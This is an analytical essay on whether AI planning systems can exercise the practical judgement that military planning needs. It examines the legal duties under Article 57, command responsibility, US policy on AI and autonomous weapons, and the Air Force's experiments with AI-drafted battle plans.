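*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), written by two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, applies Aristotle's idea of *phronesis* to military planning. *Phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, is the ability to deliberate well about particular situations. Aristotle distinguishes it from technical skill, which produces things according to fixed rules, and from philosophical wisdom, which concerns universal truths. People acquire practical wisdom through practice, as they become brave by doing brave things. It also depends on character, since nobody can deliberate well about what is good without wanting the good.

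Experience is one of several things this account requires of a planner, and they bear differently on AI. A language model has never been stuck on a blocked road, but it has trained on more histories and memoirs by people who have than any colonel could read. It lacks the feedback those people got from their mistakes. A captain who miscalculates the fuel and spends a night beside stalled trucks will probably check it twice for the rest of his career. Nobody knows how much of this a written account can pass on, and builders can narrow the gap by training systems in simulations where their plans fail. This part of the argument could therefore turn out to be wrong if systems improve.

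Having something at stake is harder to engineer. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which present AI systems do extremely well. Judgement is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and it requires a thinker who is committed to the world the symbols stand for and who minds getting it wrong. On this account, an AI planner that marks the market as empty is only reckoning, because it doesn't matter to the planner whether people are at the stalls. Smith was writing about machine learning as well as older, rule-based AI, so his argument applies to language models, while the argument about rules does not. He leaves open that a machine might one day judge, but he doesn't think present methods lead there.

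It is less clear that good planning always requires a personal stake in the outcome. An officer at a theatre headquarters a thousand kilometres from the bridge risks very little, and concern for his next promotion may distort his judgement. A commander whose friend died at the bridge last week cares a great deal, perhaps too much. James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, thinks that objections based on AI's lack of emotions oversimplify how emotions work in war. Drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with their targets, and many suffer long-term mental health problems, although many people expected them to treat killing as a video game. Johnson still opposes automating command, because he thinks AI would become a strategic actor in its own right.

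Ringquist and Thompson describe ethical action as irreducibly human. If that is part of what practical wisdom means, no AI system can ever have it. But an army can't learn from a definition what goes wrong when a system without practical wisdom produces a good plan.

### What a firefight in Afghanistan proves

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases his case for human judgement on his own worst decision. In August 2009 his platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander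 that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill, because AI "computes; it does not judge". A child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer the child's intent from context and behaviour, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

The story is an odd choice of evidence that people judge better than machines, because human judgement fails in it. Ramos had elite troops, air support and radio communications, and he had about as much at stake as anyone can. Every input pointed the same way. A machine with the same inputs might well have fired, as he did, and nothing in the episode shows a person noticing something that software would have missed. Ramos himself thinks that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions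 might have changed the outcome.

The story is better evidence for the argument from accountability. Ramos took responsibility within moments and is still explaining what he did seventeen years later, which no planning software would do. The story also suggests that good judgement depends on the conditions people work in. Somebody needed to question what everyone believed about the situation, and that is hard after twenty hours of fighting. A brigade staff with a day to plan has a better chance of doing it.

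Ramos limits his claim to close combat on the ground and allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He insists that the problem in close combat isn't data or computing power. Yet several of his reasons are cluttered streets, disguised enemies and an unstructured environment. These are reasons to expect present systems to perform poorly, but better systems might overcome them.

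### Forecasts and weights

One version of the argument rests on economics rather than a theory of wisdom. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes statistical prediction cheaper. In a passage reprinted by the business website OODA Loop, they start from the economist Herbert Simon's remark that a decision involves values, facts and inferences from both, which they call judgement, data and prediction. They argue that cheaper prediction makes data and judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread expands the market for butter. They conclude that armies will depend more on people as they use more AI.

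Some invented forecasts for the three plans in the town show the difference between predicting and judging.

| Plan | Soldiers killed | Residents killed | Days the food is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| House by house | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An AI planner might produce these numbers more accurately than a human staff, but the best plan also depends on how the commander weighs the harms. If every death counts the same, and a day without food in the district counts as three deaths, the harm totals 12 for the artillery plan, 13 for the house-by-house plan and 9 for the detour, so the brigade should take the detour. If a day without food counts as five deaths, the detour's total rises to 15 and the artillery plan is best. If the commander also counts each resident's death double, because the residents didn't choose to fight, the artillery plan's total rises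 to 22 and the house-by-house plan is best, with 14. The forecasts are the same in all three cases. COA-GPT's score leaves the residents out, which gives them a weight of zero.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's framework doesn't rule out a machine supplying the weights. They describe their model of decisions as "agnostic about implementation", meaning that people, organisations or technology could carry out the steps. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they think judgement is where humans must intervene. But OODA Loop quotes them asking when judgement will be automated and whether parts of it can't be, which suggests they consider the question open.

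If an officer asks a language model how many deaths a day of hunger is worth, it will give an answer. It could also predict a commander's answer from that commander's past choices. A machine can therefore produce such weights, and the better objection is that it has no authority to set them. In an army under civilian control, the people who decide how much danger to put on soldiers and residents hold an office, and their superiors can remove them from it. The weights a model gives to these harms come from its training text and its vendor's choices. This objection is about who may decide, so it applies however the system works and even if its weights become more sensible.

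Goldfarb and Lindsay's other points do depend on circumstances. Machine learning succeeds in commerce because data are plentiful and people agree on what they want. War usually lacks abundant unbiased data, and its objectives are controversial. Lindsay would use AI for personnel systems, administration, logistics and repairs, and expects it to do worst on problems that call for creativity and interpretation. Planning an operation involves both kinds of work, because planners have to calculate fuel needs and also decide whether to attack a town at all.

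### Compared with which commander?

The arguments so far compare AI systems with a wise commander, but real commanders are not always wise. Even experienced generals can plan badly, as they did at the Somme. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

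The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for the other side. In Schieman's summary in the journal *Existenz*, Arkin argues that robotic weapons would not feel the anger, fear or frustration that lead soldiers into error. Designers could program them to be more cautious about harm to bystanders and give them better sensors and faster processing. They would also lack some of the biases that undermine human judgement. Arkin writes in his reply to Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* that he hopes nobody will ever need such weapons, but he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

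Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that Arkin sets a low standard, requiring a machine to be morally better than the average soldier but not perfect. His view of the average soldier rests mainly on the Army Surgeon General's 2006 study of US troops in Iraq. The paper describes as "staggering" both the numbers of war crimes that troops admitted, or saw and did not report, and the number of troops who said they didn't know what a war crime was. MacIntosh imagines robots as "unbiased engines of legal purpose", and Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers psychological and moral burdens.

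Some of this also applies to planning. Officers in a headquarters are usually in less danger than a rifleman, so fear matters less. Anger is more of a problem. If the armed group killed four of the brigade's soldiers last week, the artillery plan may look better to the staff than it should. Officers also get tired, defend plans because they wrote them, and agree with generals because of their rank.

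However, Arkin's argument depends on machines following rules about as much as the argument from uncodifiable judgement does. His weapons are cautious because somebody programmed them to be. A language model learned from text written by people, including frightened and vengeful people, and telling it to be careful with civilians doesn't guarantee that it will be. So a machine's lack of feelings doesn't prove that its plans will be calm, and tests of what such models choose are better evidence than any argument in this debate.

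Calm does not guarantee restraint either. *Crimes of Dispassion* replies that systematic violence has marked some of the most destructive episodes of modern history, including colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Anger may explain why a soldier shoots a prisoner, but not why officers draw up a timetable for emptying villages. The reply therefore applies more strongly to planning than to shooting, because violence becomes systematic through planning.

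One common defence of autonomous weapons is also an argument against AI planners. *A Case for "Killer Robots"* quotes Burri (2018), who argues that such weapons don't need to be sophisticated moral thinkers or reason about entire missions, as long as a conscientious commanding officer deploys them only where they can recognise when killing is permissible. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow similarly concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit. Burri's defence assumes that a person has thought about the mission as a whole, but no one would have done so if an AI system planned the mission too.

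Bo, replying to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons as flawed. She seems to be right about planning. People will keep setting objectives and reading drafts for some time, so an army has to compare a staff that uses an AI planner with the same staff without one. A tired staff could do better work with a planner that is worse than a good colonel, but a good staff could become lazy if it used one that is better on average.

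### People under the direction of machines

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that machines will direct human soldiers, the reverse of the division of labour most armies describe. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, coined the phrase "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a human head directs a machine body. Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs, with a machine head and human bodies, because AI is advancing faster than robotics. Software can already set priorities and combine reports from drones, satellites and helmet cameras, but robots still struggle with mud, rubble and stairs. This makes the officer who assigns tasks easier to replace than the soldier who clears the building.

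They point to civilian work where this has happened. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide what must be shipped, and handheld devices show workers what to fetch and where to find it. An algorithm also chooses where goods are stored, so workers couldn't find them without it. Long-haul truckers increasingly follow routes from logistics software that also monitors their driving.

Sparrow and Henschke go beyond prediction and claim that there will often be an ethical imperative to put people under a machine's command. They write that as the pace of operations increases, moving some command functions to AI will help prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive. In a case like that of the Rangers in Khost, a system that tracked every friendly soldier's position might have stopped Ramos from giving the order. A warning from the system could also have stopped him. Ramos would use the system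 this way, and a warning leaves the decision with the officer unless there is no time to read it.

Their examples show that much managerial work needs less wisdom than managers think. But the warehouse has an agreed goal, which is to ship parcels quickly, and nobody has to weigh that goal against people's lives. Some military tasks are similar, and Sparrow and Henschke mention areas where every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target. In the town, the goal itself is in dispute, because speed, the safety of the brigade's soldiers and the safety of the residents compete. A machine that assigned tasks efficiently there would be acting on whatever weights it had for these three.

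### Advice that nobody can explain

An AI planner might often be right even though neither its builders nor its users can say why. Refusing its advice on principle would be strange, because commanders already act on judgements they can't explain. Clausewitz called the ability to make such judgements *coup d'œil*. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes it as a cultivated capacity for rapid, holistic synthesis. A sensible lieutenant also listens to a sergeant who says that a street feels wrong, even if the sergeant can't explain why.

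A lieutenant listens to a sergeant who has been right before. An AI planner could earn trust in its predictions the same way, such as whether a river crossing will carry loaded trucks or whether an armed group will withdraw at night. But it would need a record of accurate predictions in similar conditions, which is hard to build because wars are rare and enemies change their methods once they notice a pattern.

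A record of correct predictions doesn't show that a system gives the right weight to lives and time. If it recommends accepting ten deaths in the market to save three days, events can confirm its estimate of ten deaths, but not that saving three days was worth them. A commander can reasonably rely on a forecast from a system that nobody understands, but someone still has to give reasons for accepting those deaths to save time.

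### Whether relying on AI weakens judgement

Ringquist and Thompson worry mainly about how years of using an AI planner affect the people who use it. If officers become wise by deliberating, an officer who keeps accepting the system's answer misses that practice. They call the result moral deskilling, and they think it can happen even when the system improves decisions. They connect it with Aristotle's idea of *akrasia*, or weakness of will, because a fast and technically sound answer tempts people to skip deliberating. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that relying on AI can also erode *coup d'œil*, which they say officers develop through education, experience and repeated independent judgement. They add that when everyone relies on similar AI systems, fewer people think differently enough to notice a surprise or a deception.

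Ringquist and Thompson answer much of this argument themselves. They don't oppose the use of AI, and they write that a person who routinely ignores tools that could improve decisions may lack prudence, which is also a virtue. They propose that military schools teach the staff processes both with and without AI and train officers against overreliance. Officers will need to know how to plan without AI anyway, since it may sometimes be unavailable. Much of what junior officers do in a planning staff, such as copying grid references into an order, probably teaches them little about weighing lives. If an AI planner took over that work and the staff spent the time arguing about the detour, officers might get more practice in judgement than they do now.

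The seriousness of this loss depends on the other arguments. If AI planners came to judge as well as people, and nobody needed to answer for their plans, losing human judgement would be a bit like losing the skill of navigating by the stars. The loss would be much worse if people still had to review the plans. Today's colonels can criticise an AI planner's draft partly because they spent years writing their own. Their replacements may have spent those years approving drafts, but would still have to notice when a plan wrongly assumes that the market is empty.

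Ringquist and Thompson base their argument on Aristotle, not on measurements of officers before and after years of work with an AI planner. Such measurements would take most of a career to collect, and the first officers who learned to plan with a language model are still junior.

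## What the law and military rules require of people who plan

An army must obey the law of war when it plans an attack. The most detailed legal rules on planning are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article's central duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Only people could plan or decide upon an attack when diplomats agreed on that wording, and lawyers now disagree about whether it rules out a machine doing so.

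### Article 57 in the town

Article 57 begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) argues that this duty has legal force of its own and covers troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting starts. Quéguiner was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law. On his reading, the duty covers the route of the brigade's armour down the main street, so even an AI planner that produces only routes and timetables would be doing work that the law regulates.

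Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They don't have to be right every time, but according to Quéguiner, they must use the most effective means reasonably available, look for more information when in doubt, and update their information if time has passed since they planned the attack. An attack based on mere suspicion breaks the rule. In Iraq in 2003, American forces reportedly struck buildings where the evidence, including satellite phone intercepts, placed an enemy leader. Quéguiner doubts that these strikes were legal, because the forces had no firm knowledge of who the target was.

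Software can do much of this checking, and a brigade that has a tool for finding people in buildings may be required to use it. But an AI planner can make doubtful information look certain. If it reduces a week-old report to an "empty" label on the market quarter, the staff will see no reason to check again, even though the report's age should oblige them to.

Planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. To do this, they need alternatives to compare. The artillery plan can't meet the duty if nobody considered using infantry or smaller shells, or attacking on a day without a market. An AI planner could help by drafting alternatives, but it would also raise the standard, since a staff that can draft thirty plans in an hour will struggle to argue that no safer one was feasible. Planners can properly estimate the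 expected harm only after they have applied these precautions (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021).

That estimate goes into the proportionality test, under which planners must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, distinguishes precautions required only as far as feasible from those without that limit. Proportionality is in the second group, so if every feasible attack would cause excessive civilian harm, the brigade must not attack.

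Proportionality is the duty in Article 57 that most clearly depends on judgement, because the treaty gives no formula for weighing harm to ten residents against the military value of a bridge. The test is also narrower than the commander's decision, so a plan can pass it and still be the wrong plan. For example, three more days of hunger in the district have no obvious place in the test, because they are neither a military advantage nor a harm that the attack causes. Lawyers disagree about how far the safety of the brigade's own soldiers counts.

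After approval, the brigade must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The rule does not specify to whom this must become apparent. The Sanremo paper ties precautions to people who have the authority and practical ability to take them, and describes the duty as continuing up to the attack and sometimes during it. Suppose the order goes out at 0400 and a watch officer sees stallholders arriving at 0420. An automated monitor might have spotted them sooner, but spotting them helps only if someone has given the monitor or the officer the power to stop the guns.

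Article 57 also requires an effective warning to civilians unless circumstances prevent it, so the planners of a surprise attack need a reason for not giving one.

All of this takes time. According to a Human Rights Watch account of the 2003 war, cited by Quéguiner, US assessments of civilian harm usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance but worse for targets that appeared suddenly. For sudden targets, staffs may use a faster analysis with preset criteria, but they still have to take practical precautions. An AI planner could improve this faster analysis, or it could lead a headquarters to treat every target as urgent.

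### Whether "those who plan" must be people

Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require human judgement. He thinks autonomous weapons may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. He adds that states disagree widely on the matter, so nobody can claim that a prohibition already exists. He also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who considers the law's focus on human beings merely a product of its history.

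The ICRC took the opposite view in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes. It said that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that the design and use of decision-support systems, as well as weapons, "must enable combatants to make these judgements". An AI planner is a decision-support system, so this statement applies to it directly, unlike most of the legal debate.

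Jensen is right that the text doesn't mention human judgement. But he writes about what weapons might do in future, and his article doesn't show that any existing planning software can weigh ten residents against a bridge. His reading also leaves open who breaks the law when the analysis is wrong, since software has no legal duties.

Quéguiner describes targeting as a chain with a level of liability at every link. Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, and planners are liable if they have reliable information but still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. If software takes over a link, the duty has to pass to somebody, most plausibly the officer who relied on the output. That officer can hardly have done everything feasible without knowing whether the software counted civilians at all. The officer could also be legally responsible for a judgement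 they never made. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn of this kind of mismatch between legal and moral responsibility when armies use AI for value judgements, in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*.

### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are among the states that have not ratified Additional Protocol I. They are bound instead by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC's casebook matches the parts of Article 57 with Rules 15 to 21 in the organisation's study of customary law. The US government has criticised the study's methods, but the Pentagon's own law of war manual requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks. The brigade would therefore have to check the market under US rules too, though Pentagon lawyers may argue about details.

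Customary law would matter in the town even if the brigade's country had ratified the Protocol, because the Protocol mainly governs wars between states and this brigade is fighting an armed group. According to the ICRC, the rules on conducting hostilities also exist in customary law, which applies to both kinds of conflict.

Some states that did join attached declarations about who must take the precautions. Switzerland at first accepted the duties of planners only for commanders at battalion level and above, which would still have covered a brigade staff, and later withdrew that limit.

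### Command responsibility when nobody committed a crime

If the shells kill eleven people in the market, the commander may face a charge for their own actions. Command responsibility is a separate form of liability, for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of others. Article 87 of the Protocol requires states to have their commanders prevent and report breaches and make sure subordinates know their duties. Under Article 86, the fact that a subordinate committed a breach does not excuse a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it.

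Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, turns this into criminal liability. To convict a military commander under it, prosecutors have to prove five things:

1. Forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The commander had effective command or authority over those forces, and effective control of them.
3. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
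4. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Command responsibility covers a colonel who hears that one of his platoons is shooting prisoners and does nothing to stop it, but it fits the shelling of the market badly. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but only in wars between states. In a war against an armed group, like the brigade's, the nearest crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The gunners and the officer who typed in the objective believed the quarter was empty. The AI planner had the wrong entry on its map, but the court tries only human beings. Since no subordinate committed a crime, the case against the commander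 fails on the first element, however much control the commander had.

Suppose the vendor had warned the commander that the planner often misses markets. The commander would look much worse, but would still know only that the tool was faulty, and Article 28 requires knowledge (or culpable ignorance) of a crime. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with drones. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation, the tanks scatter, and the swarm breaks the law while hunting them one by one. It is unclear whether the officer who approved the original target could then be held responsible as a commander.

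Lawmakers could treat an AI system as a subordinate, but they would then have to explain how software forms a criminal intention. A simpler remedy would be to create an offence of recklessly relying on a system, which would not require anyone else to have committed a crime.

A careless commander can still be liable. A commander who knew that a market was full of people and had it shelled anyway could be directly guilty of attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for that crime, though the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States, Israel, Russia, China and India have not joined that statute. National military law often goes further. For example, an American officer can face a court-martial for negligent dereliction of duty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is also responsible for everything its armed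 forces do, even if no individual is found guilty of a crime. It may owe compensation, but victims' families rarely have a court where they can claim it.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, drafts five sets of procedures for units that use algorithmic targeting, because official doctrine does not yet provide them. It finds that Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulas, all based on the same law.

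### A directive about weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test the weapons against enemies who adapt. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to a 2023 statement that Breaking Defense quoted.

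Nobody has officially defined "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That makes some sense, because a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a brigade staff has a day to plan. But a staff officer can't learn from the directive whether ten minutes with a summary is enough.

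For AI planners, the directive's scope matters more than its vagueness. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and COA-GPT, the US Army laboratory's planner, is not a weapon. It also excludes unguided munitions. If an AI planner picks a building and gunners fire unguided shells at it, the directive may not apply to any step, from drafting the plan to firing the shells.

The directive may not require senior review of a guided weapon even when an AI planner chooses the target. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. An operator who types in the planner's coordinates probably still counts as having selected the target. Just Security also finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to the "agentic warfare" that Scale AI describes, in which AI agents plan and carry out chains of actions.

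The department's five ethical principles for AI, from 2020, apply more broadly than the directive. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. This covers planning software, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in the directive.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. Military Times still cited the 2023 text in its report on a mid-September congressional hearing, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

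The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which would be hard to reconcile with an AI system that issued orders on its own authority. Its accountability clause makes commanders answerable only for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reads the memorandum more broadly, as making commanders responsible for appropriate use of AI in general. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he approves of that principle but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

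### The "AI-first" force

The Pentagon was pushing to use AI in more of its work while the directive awaited its update. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, which according to Military Times means redesigning workflows and operational concepts around current AI. One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work from campaign planning to strikes. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that by May the department had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks.

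*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes another order from January that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. This also affects planners, because under an "any lawful use" contract a vendor cannot forbid an army to let its model select a course of action, and the only limits left are the law and the army's own rules.

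In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. The command is still a proposal. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it alone if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and some of its budget powers may need legislation.

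The command's mission is to build and supply unmanned systems, and its published description does not cover who approves a plan. The command could still affect planning, because as machines carry out more of an order, fewer people read it before it takes effect. A battalion commander ordered to shell the market quarter can call the brigade and ask who checked the order, whereas a fleet of drones will carry it out without asking.

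Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Liang, systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the military could not use AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would also have to study how AI affects essential military skills, which critics of AI planning fear will be lost. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was still uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

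### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations weapons convention for more than a decade. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict, and to limit the rest. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met these goals, partly because governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

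The expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. States decide by consensus under the convention, so a single state can block an agreement. Even a decision to negotiate would only have started work on a treaty. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026.

A treaty based on the group's drafts would probably not cover AI planners, because the drafts deal with weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, while a planner sends text to a battalion. The General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI in December 2024, but its resolutions don't bind states.

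### Rules that a signature can cancel

Neither a US president nor a defence secretary can cancel the customary duty to verify a target or exempt a brigade from it. Almost all the rules specific to AI are easier to remove. One sentence in the June memorandum replaced the Biden administration's memorandum and its associated guidance, and the June memorandum's final section states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress.

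Some of the policy is weaker still, such as the six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon issued in 2021. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Her office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for tactical decision-making. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

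A statute is harder to withdraw, but an administration can neglect it. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians. Military Times reports that in May the department's inspector general found that the Pentagon's wider programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

The Pentagon has stricter rules for AI-written code than for AI-written plans. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a software instruction that took effect in September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as unverified input. Teams must record which model and version they used, and a person must review and approve changes that affect safety. Someone therefore has to check line by line any change a language model makes to safety-critical software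 in an artillery computer, but there seems to be no comparable department-wide instruction for when the model drafts the plan that tells the artillery where to fire. Army doctrine has the commander approve the order, but it sets no minimum time for reading an AI draft and does not require anyone to find out what the draft leaves out.

The law also doesn't require the Pentagon to disclose afterwards whether AI was involved. Its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties doesn't have to identify AI's part in an incident, though a witness at the September hearing proposed adding that requirement. Under current rules, the report could list the eleven deaths in the market without mentioning that an AI planner had ranked the artillery plan first.

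## Tests of plans and choices made by AI systems

Armies and companies publish little about how well AI planners work. Park and colleagues attribute this to security rules and commercial secrecy, and note that few public evaluations exist of systems that automate planning from start to finish. The US Air Force has released some figures on software that drafts plans, which help to show whether a machine can produce a workable plan. Several researchers have also put ordinary language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do. These games come closer to testing judgement, although they differ greatly from planning for a brigade outside a town.

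### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH-2, held in July, crews had to choose the best available weapon for destroying a target that someone had already identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team watched crews do this without help and then had two weeks to build software for it. The Air Force then compared the speed, number and quality of solutions from crews working with and without the software.

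In the town, the software would pick the guns after the commander had decided to shell the buildings by the bridge.

That September, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, told reporters that crews had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The claim that AI plans 400 times faster comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). It compares the average time per plan, which was about 320 seconds for the crews and 0.8 seconds for the software.

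The software's speed advantage depends on which figures are compared. A commander who wants to see all the plans before choosing waits 960 seconds for the crew and 8 for the software, a factor of 120. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the general's comparison as one plan in 10 seconds against 16 minutes, a factor of 96. According to the official release, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds.

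The software is very fast by any of these figures, so the exact factor hardly matters. The bigger problem is that they all cover only the software's time. The Air Force designed its final demonstrations to compare crews with and without software, but the release doesn't give how long crews with software took to choose an answer. Choosing could take them a long time, since they had 300 options for each problem.

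General Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. "Hallucination" usually means an invented fact, but this error was an omission, which is harder to catch. An officer can spot a nonexistent aircraft by checking the list of aircraft, but has to think of the weather to notice that a plan ignores it.

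The official release is more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and adds that one adjustment to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because crews also produce plans that don't work. But the release gives no error rate for the crews, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did badly. The 90% figure is an estimate. General Claude blamed the errors on the two-week schedule, which left too little time for checks, a reasonable explanation for a prototype.

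### The tool that scored 97%

For DASH-3, which began in September, the Air Force wanted complete courses of action. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after their own were attacked, to stranger ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Seven teams brought tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the software took less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The account rated 97% of the best tool's plans as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

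The human planners lost heavily to a tool with no experience, which counts against the view that competent planning always requires it. But the size of the gap somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave many of the reasons himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

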